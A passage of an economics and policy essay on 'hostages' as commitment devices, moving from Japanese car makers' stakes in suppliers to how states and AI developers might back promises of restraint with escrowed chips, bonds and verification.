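The most detailed field evidence comes from Japanese car makers, which often own small stakes in the companies that supply their parts. Ahmadjian and Oxley (2006), in *Using Hostages to Support Exchange*, asked whether these stakes work as hostages given by the car maker. They found that car makers held shares in the suppliers that would otherwise have been most vulnerable to mistreatment. Where a car maker held no shares, it tended to give more business to suppliers that had committed more of their capacity to it. Ahmadjian and Oxley regard this extra business as a weaker hostage, suited to cases where the supplier has less at risk.

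Williamson's theory predicts both patterns, but they are correlations, and it isn't obvious why a shareholding counts as a hostage. Toyota keeps its shares even if it squeezes a supplier. The stakes are also mostly small, with a median of about 9 percent for Toyota and less than 5 percent for Honda in one sample of listed suppliers. Ahmadjian and Oxley argue that the car maker mainly puts its reputation at risk, because directories publish these shareholdings and Japanese firms expect a part-owner to look after its supplier. On this account, the shares make the promise public, and a car maker that breaks it loses its good name.

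A second study examined what happened when demand fell. *Vertical Relationships, Hostages, and Supplier Performance in the Japanese Automotive Industry*, a working paper by Ahmadjian and Oxley (final version 2013), covers 132 listed suppliers to eleven car makers between 1984 and 1996, though most of the analysis uses the 92 with complete data. Japanese car sales fell every year from 1992 to 1995, after the country's asset bubble burst. If shareholdings are hostages, car makers should have protected the suppliers they partly owned ("affiliated" suppliers in the study) during this decline.

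The slump hurt affiliated suppliers somewhat less than unaffiliated ones. With changes in the car makers' own sales accounted for, it reduced sales by about 2.9 percent at unaffiliated suppliers and about 1.2 percent at affiliated ones. Return on assets, which averaged about 4 percent over the period, fell by almost one percentage point at unaffiliated suppliers and by much less at affiliated ones.

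Contrary to prediction, affiliated suppliers were also more sensitive than unaffiliated ones to ordinary ups and downs in their customers' sales. When a car maker's sales fell by 10 percent, sales fell by about 1.6 percent at unaffiliated suppliers and 2.4 percent at affiliated ones. Taken together, these estimates imply that an affiliated supplier's protection during the slump would have disappeared if its customer's sales had fallen by nearly a fifth.

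Ahmadjian and Oxley think that affiliated suppliers adjust their output to suit the car maker, and that the car maker compensates them in other ways. Their interviews partly support this. Executives described sending managers and engineers to struggling suppliers, asking banks to be lenient with them, and considering each supplier's profits when setting prices. "We want our suppliers to have a similar profit level," one said. Affiliated suppliers' profits also varied less with their sales than other suppliers' profits did, as one would expect if the car makers were helping them. So a car maker may be keeping a promise to look after its suppliers while breaking the narrower promise in Williamson's model, to keep taking deliveries.

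The study can't show directly that car makers moved orders from one group to the other, because its sales figures cover each supplier's business with all its customers and don't separate prices from quantities. The shareholdings also stayed the same throughout, so the study can't compare a supplier before and after it received a hostage. Car makers may have protected affiliated suppliers because their parts were harder to replace, regardless of the shareholdings.

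On average, affiliated suppliers were no more profitable than the others. This counts against the theory that affiliation was a kind of insurance, with suppliers accepting lower profits in return for steadier ones. The result doesn't show whether the hostages were useful, because in Williamson's model the buyer benefits through a lower price. Testing for that would require price data, which Ahmadjian and Oxley didn't have.

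### Hostages or long relationships?

Other field studies find similar patterns. Koss (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Transactions*, looks at fishers and the processors that buy their catch. Raw fish spoils, so a fisher with a fresh catch is in a poor position to haggle. Koss's hypothesis is that processors make up for this by taking on costs specific to the relationship, such as financing boats and gear. Ahmadjian and Oxley list this work, along with Erin Anderson and Barton Weitz's 1992 study of pledges between manufacturers and distributors, among research in which one side's investments look like an attempt to reassure the other. They add that several surveys measured how committed the partners felt and what profits they expected. These measures are useful, but a partner can feel committed for many reasons besides the other side's investments.

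The most obvious reason is that the two have dealt with each other for years and hope to continue. Raub separates this into learning, where people judge a partner by past conduct, and control, where they behave well because the partner could punish them later. Both are stronger when information passes between other firms. An experimenter can largely remove these influences by pairing strangers for a single round, but researchers studying Japanese car makers can't, because the firms typically keep their main suppliers for decades and many of the shareholdings are just as old.

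The habits of the buyer may matter more than the features of the transaction. *Economies of scope and relational contracts* (Helper and Munasib, 2022) used US customs data on every component that vehicle manufacturers imported. Japanese manufacturers had half as many suppliers per part as American ones, and their relationships lasted 70 percent longer, even after controlling for the type of product. Toyota collaborates with all its suppliers, including those that sell it basic commodities. A commodity supplier has little specialised equipment to protect, so under Williamson's theory Toyota has no particular reason to reassure it.

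Mutual exposure may also help by changing how people work together. In a study of purchasing by two American car makers, Gulati and Sytch (2007) found that the manufacturer got better results when it and its supplier relied heavily on each other. They attribute this to trust, joint work and better exchange of information. A hostage might start such a relationship, but fear of losing it may have little effect on how well the relationship works afterward.

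The best chance of separating these explanations is to study relationships that continue after the hostage is gone. Something like this has happened in Japan since the late 1990s, as foreign ownership grew and the old networks of shareholdings partly broke up. If car makers treated suppliers worse after selling their shares in them, the shares probably mattered. The test still wouldn't be clean, because a car maker might sell its shares in the suppliers it no longer planned to support.

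Broader support for transaction cost economics doesn't settle the matter either, because hostages are only one of the safeguards the theory allows for. Macher and Richman (2008), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, reviewed empirical work across the social sciences and found considerable support for many of the theory's central claims.

### Investing without a hostage

Kang, Mahoney and Tan (2009), in *Why Firms Make Unilateral Investments Specific to Other Firms*, studied suppliers that make goods for other companies to sell under their own brands. These suppliers often made specialised investments although their customers committed nothing in return. On a simple reading of Williamson, the suppliers should have charged more, used general-purpose equipment or refused the work.

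Kang, Mahoney and Tan explain this by what the supplier gains beyond the original deal. A factory that learns to meet one demanding customer's standards may win more orders from that customer, or use its new skills and reputation to attract others, even if the equipment is useless to anyone else.

Williamson's model can accommodate this with a small change. In the earlier example, the supplier invests 0.15 and has to charge 0.50 if the buyer posts no hostage. Suppose the supplier also expects to gain 0.05 from what it learns, whether or not the buyer cancels. Only 0.10 of its investment is then at risk, and the price without a hostage falls to about 0.36. The buyer's expected benefit rises from 0.125 to about 0.208, compared with 0.22 if it posted a full cash bond. A bond would still add about 0.012, but the buyer might reasonably decide that this wasn't worth the paperwork or the risk that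 the supplier would seize the bond.

One-sided investment is therefore compatible with Williamson's reasoning, as long as the supplier has counted its gains correctly. It also makes the field evidence harder to interpret, because a supplier that invests after its customer has bought shares or offered an exclusive territory might have invested anyway.

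## Could AI developers and states use hostages to back their promises?

A firm can sue a partner that breaks a contract, but a state usually has no court to turn to. Morrison (1994) explains in *Efficient Breach of International Agreements* that an international tribunal can hear a dispute only if both states agree to it, and that the United Nations Security Council had never used its power to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice. Beth and Robert Yarbrough applied the idea of economic hostages to trade agreements in 1986. Their follow-up article, *Cooperation in the liberalization of international trade* (1987), cites Williamson's 1983 article and his 1985 book.

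A country whose industries have invested to serve one foreign market is in a similar position to the engineering firm with its press line. In a later book that Morrison quotes, the Yarbroughs predict that a country will open its markets unilaterally only if it has good alternatives and little investment of this kind to lose. Foreign investment raises a similar problem. Once a company has built a copper mine abroad, it has done its part. The host government then only has to leave the mine in the company's hands, but governments have often given in to the temptation to seize it.

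The timing of a hostage also matters. The Yarbroughs gave the antidumping bond as an example of collateral. A foreign company posts this bond at the start of a United States case accusing it of selling its goods at unfairly low prices. Morrison objects that this is too late to make the company comply. The bond only ensures that the company pays the duty if it loses.

### A promise not to dominate

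Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a much harder promise, that the United States would never use a lead in AI to threaten another country's survival. American companies may build AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task well before anyone else does, and their government could buy these systems or take them over. Some analysts think this would give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could get its way against any rival indefinitely. Patell and Guest consider this far from certain, but a rival that feared it might start a war to prevent it. The United States would therefore benefit if it could make its promise credible.

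Patell and Guest arrive at something close to Williamson's hostage by asking which kinds of cost could make the promise credible. They don't cite Williamson, but draw on Schelling and on the international relations scholars James Fearon, Robert Powell and Kai Quek.

To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and that either government would lose 30 in a preventive war. The United States could try to show goodwill through a sunk cost, which it pays whatever it does later. A restrained government would pay up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 130, because it would avoid the war and also gain the 100. The rival therefore learns nothing from the payment, since an aggressive government would match any amount a restrained one would pay. The payment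 doesn't change the later decision either, because the money is gone whether or not the government keeps its word.

A forfeitable deposit does change that decision. If the United States deposits 120 and gets it back only by keeping the promise, even an aggressive government would lose 20 by breaking it. Patell and Guest call this a reducible cost, and show that the deposit must be at least as large as the gain from dominance. This is the earlier deterrence test with forfeiture certain. Both kinds of government would post the deposit, so in Raub's terms it binds the government without signalling which kind it is. The exception is an aggressive government so afraid of losing its lead that it would rather fight at once than hold back, because its refusal to post the deposit would reveal that it is aggressive.

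A public promise also puts the country's reputation at risk. But a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation may not care much about its reputation, so Patell and Guest look for something more tangible to put at risk.

### Three difficulties with escrow

Patell and Guest propose an escrow, in which an independent third party holds American money or other assets and returns them if the United States keeps its promise. It isn't clear when the third party should return them. If it returns them on a fixed date, the United States can wait until then and break the promise afterward. Patell and Guest suggest using computer chips, because the United States could leave them indefinitely in a country it doesn't control and still run them remotely. Alternatively, the third party could hold the assets until some years after American AI reaches an agreed level, which would give rivals time to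 catch up or negotiate.

It is also hard to know how much to deposit. Powerful AI could make the United States so rich that a sum which looks enormous today would seem trivial, and it could also make dominance more valuable. This is part of what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, which is that a commitment has to hold after the country that made it has become far stronger. They suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows or, more speculatively, depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI can't make more plentiful. An artefact would make a good ugly princess because its owner may value it far more than anyone else does, but it's hard to imagine a government giving up world domination to save one.

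Finally, the United States might take its assets back by force. The holder could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on a rival, so the United States would have to strike the holder and the rival at the same time. This makes an attack harder, but only if the holder really would destroy the assets. Morrison points out that the holder of a hostage usually does better by accepting even a small payment than by destroying it, and a country with overwhelming power could offer a large payment or make a serious threat.

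One way around this is to remove the holder's choice. Patell and Guest describe automatic degradation, such as a switch that cuts power to important military data centres when it detects an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a somewhat similar trigger. If one party reported serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. An automatic penalty makes forfeiture more certain after a breach, but it makes a false alarm more dangerous, especially if an enemy can cause one.

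Leaders who sincerely promise restraint may also lose office, or may find that they want dominance once they can have it. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In their model, a rival that doubts the promise will refrain from attacking only if it thinks the chance of aggression is low enough. For example, if the rival would lose 30 from a preventive war and 300 from being dominated, it will tolerate a risk of up to 10 percent. By the model's logic, however, a deposit of 120 would still restrain new leaders who valued dominance at 100, but not leaders who valued it at 150. So the deposit has to be large enough to restrain whoever might come to power, which makes the right amount even harder to judge.

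The promise doesn't have to be perfect, because rivals are also uncertain about the threat. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it. The overall risk is 12.5 percent. A hostage that reduced only the last chance, from 50 to 40 percent, would lower the risk to the 10 percent that the rival can tolerate. Patell and Guest are therefore more hopeful about restraint under realistic uncertainty than in the worst case, although they think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like an escrow today.

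### Chips in someone else's country

Patell and Guest cite *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) for the idea of holding chips abroad. Harack and colleagues were working on a different problem, which was how one state could prove that its AI work complied with an agreement without revealing secrets. They propose a data centre in a neutral country, where both sides inspect the hardware and nothing normally enters or leaves without their joint consent. If states also did some of their ordinary AI work there, any state that quit the agreement would risk losing the chips it used for that work. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could move more chips there gradually and in lockstep. This fits the laboratory finding that people who want to cooperate accept more vulnerability when they can increase it step by step.

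Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the host country can always seize the building by force. They don't expect a centre used only for verification to give its host much power, and they suggest putting centres in several countries so that no host can extract concessions by threatening to shut one down.

Under the hostage model, a further worry about a large centre full of chips that do ordinary work is that the host would value the chips too. This makes them closer to collateral than to an "ugly princess", Williamson's term for a hostage that the giver values but the holder has little wish to keep. A host that wanted its own AI industry would have a reason to claim a breach and seize the chips, much as a government may find a pretext to take over a foreign-owned copper mine. Using several hosts would limit the loss from any one seizure, but each host would still be tempted to seize the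 chips it held.

The chips would be less tempting if they couldn't run without the owner's permission. Harack and colleagues discuss a related arrangement in which a state keeps its chips at home but needs licences from the other side to use them. A state that left the agreement might then find its chips very hard to use, and the other side wouldn't gain any chips by withholding the licences. Harack and colleagues compare this mutual vulnerability to nuclear deterrence.

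A hostage that is useless to its holder may still not be safe if the holder is a rival. A supplier of car doors gains nothing when its customer loses a keepsake that is worthless to others, but a state in an AI race may gain a great deal when its competitor's chips stop working. Morrison describes a debate among political scientists over whether states care about being ahead of others as well as about being better off. Some of them think that being ahead matters mainly in security. If they are right, such a hostage protects trading partners better than it protects the states that most need to reassure each other.

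### What could developers put at risk?

As of late 2026, no AI developer appears to have put up an asset that it would lose if it broke a safety promise. Developers publish safety policies, but a company that departs from its policy mainly risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

Researchers studied pledges between developers well before the current generation of AI systems. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled a short race for a large prize. Each team can take safety precautions, which require money and time, or skip them and move faster at the risk of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Over time, teams copy the most successful strategies.

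If skipping precautions makes a team 50 percent faster, teams learn to take precautions without outside pressure when the risk of disaster is above about 78 percent. When the risk is below about 33 percent, they are jointly better off skipping precautions. Between those levels, they would do better if everyone took precautions, but they mostly learn to skip them. Punishing every team that skips precautions can help in this middle range, but it discourages worthwhile risks when the danger is low.

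Han and colleagues instead let teams choose whether to pledge. The pledge takes effect only if both teams agree, and a team that breaks it faces a penalty that slows its development. Either an outside institution or the other team imposes the penalty, and the other team may slow itself down by doing so. A team that refuses to pledge faces no penalty, but its rival can then skip precautions too. Han and colleagues found that these pledges led to socially beneficial outcomes at every level of risk.

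This result gives some support for letting developers choose their promises and then penalising those who break them. It isn't evidence for hostages in particular, because nobody in the model posts an asset, and teams can see whether a partner skipped precautions. In the model, a disaster also wipes out only the risk-taker's own winnings. If disasters hurt the public as well, fewer of the risks would be worth taking.

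AI risk bonds, modeled on the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes, would put money in escrow. A developer specifies a harmful outcome in advance, and investors put up the money. If the outcome occurs, some or all of the money goes to the victims. Otherwise the investors get it back with a return, which has to be higher for a riskier system. If a safe investment pays 4 percent, an investor who cares only about the average return would want about 6.1 percent from a bond with a 2 percent chance of total loss, and about 15.6 percent if the chance were 10 percent.

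The higher return gives the developer a reason to make its system safer before it sells the bond. But the investors lose the money after an accident, so the bond isn't a hostage given by the developer. Once it has sold the bond, the developer mainly worries about having to pay more for the next one.

A bond that compensates victims also has a different trigger from one that a developer forfeits for breaking a promise. A developer can keep all its promises and still cause an accident, which calls for compensation, or skip a promised safety test without causing an accident, which calls for forfeiture. The right amounts differ too, because compensation depends on the harm, while deterrence depends on what the developer gained by cheating. Williamson could use one bond for both purposes because his supplier holds the bond and also suffers the loss if the buyer cancels, but the victims of an AI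 accident may be strangers to whom no one promised anything.

### Keeping the hostage large enough

Under the earlier test, a hostage deters a party from breaking its promise when q × h > g. Growing AI power is likely to raise g, the gain from breaking the promise, and it makes a hostage of any fixed value h matter less.

A bond large enough to deter a developer from cheating may soon become too small if the developer grows quickly. Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion a quarter posts a $1 billion bond, and its revenue then grows tenfold. The bond falls from half of quarterly revenue to 5 percent, and it would have to increase to $10 billion to equal half again. Revenue is only a rough guide to what a developer could gain by cheating.

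A developer could instead pledge some of its own shares, which would become more valuable as the company grew. But if the owners pledged 5 percent of the shares and were certain to lose them after a breach, they would still gain from any breach that raised the company's value by more than about 5.3 percent. Pledging shares to a rival developer might also attract the kind of antitrust suspicion that Williamson complained about.

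Better verification helps by raising q, the chance of detection and forfeiture. Some promises are harder to verify than others. A country would probably notice an attack that threatened its survival, so Patell and Guest worry more about whether anyone could still punish the United States. Secret AI development is much easier to miss. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. They would enforce it by monitoring chips, imposing sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting forbidden projects. A hostage could add to those penalties, but someone would still have to find the violation.

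Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of such a regime to fail as violations require less computing power. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners but identified the buildings housing only 15 percent of the total. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If better algorithms let a developer break the agreement with a few hundred chips, q could fall sharply even if inspectors worked as well as before.

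A company may have evidence of whether it kept a promise, but the evidence may be too sensitive to share. Suppose a developer promises to limit how much it lets AI speed up its research. The best evidence would be its internal data, which it might refuse to publish because the data could help other developers move faster. A rival holding the developer's bond then couldn't check for itself whether the developer had kept the promise.

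An outside evaluator with access to the internal data could perhaps decide whether the developer forfeits the bond, like the arbitrator in Friedman's anonymous trades. Other developers would have to trust the evaluator without seeing the evidence. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms. Such tools would also make hostages more practical, because a holder could confirm a breach without learning how the developer's systems work.

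Verification may be useless if it comes after a catastrophe. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argue that AI could do so much harm that later penalties would not matter, so an agreement has to prevent violations as well as deter them. They favour chips with a secure processor that blocks forbidden computations, such as a training run that is too large or continues before the system has passed its safety tests. A developer might still post a bond that it would forfeit for tampering with the processor, if inspectors could catch the breach before it did much damage.
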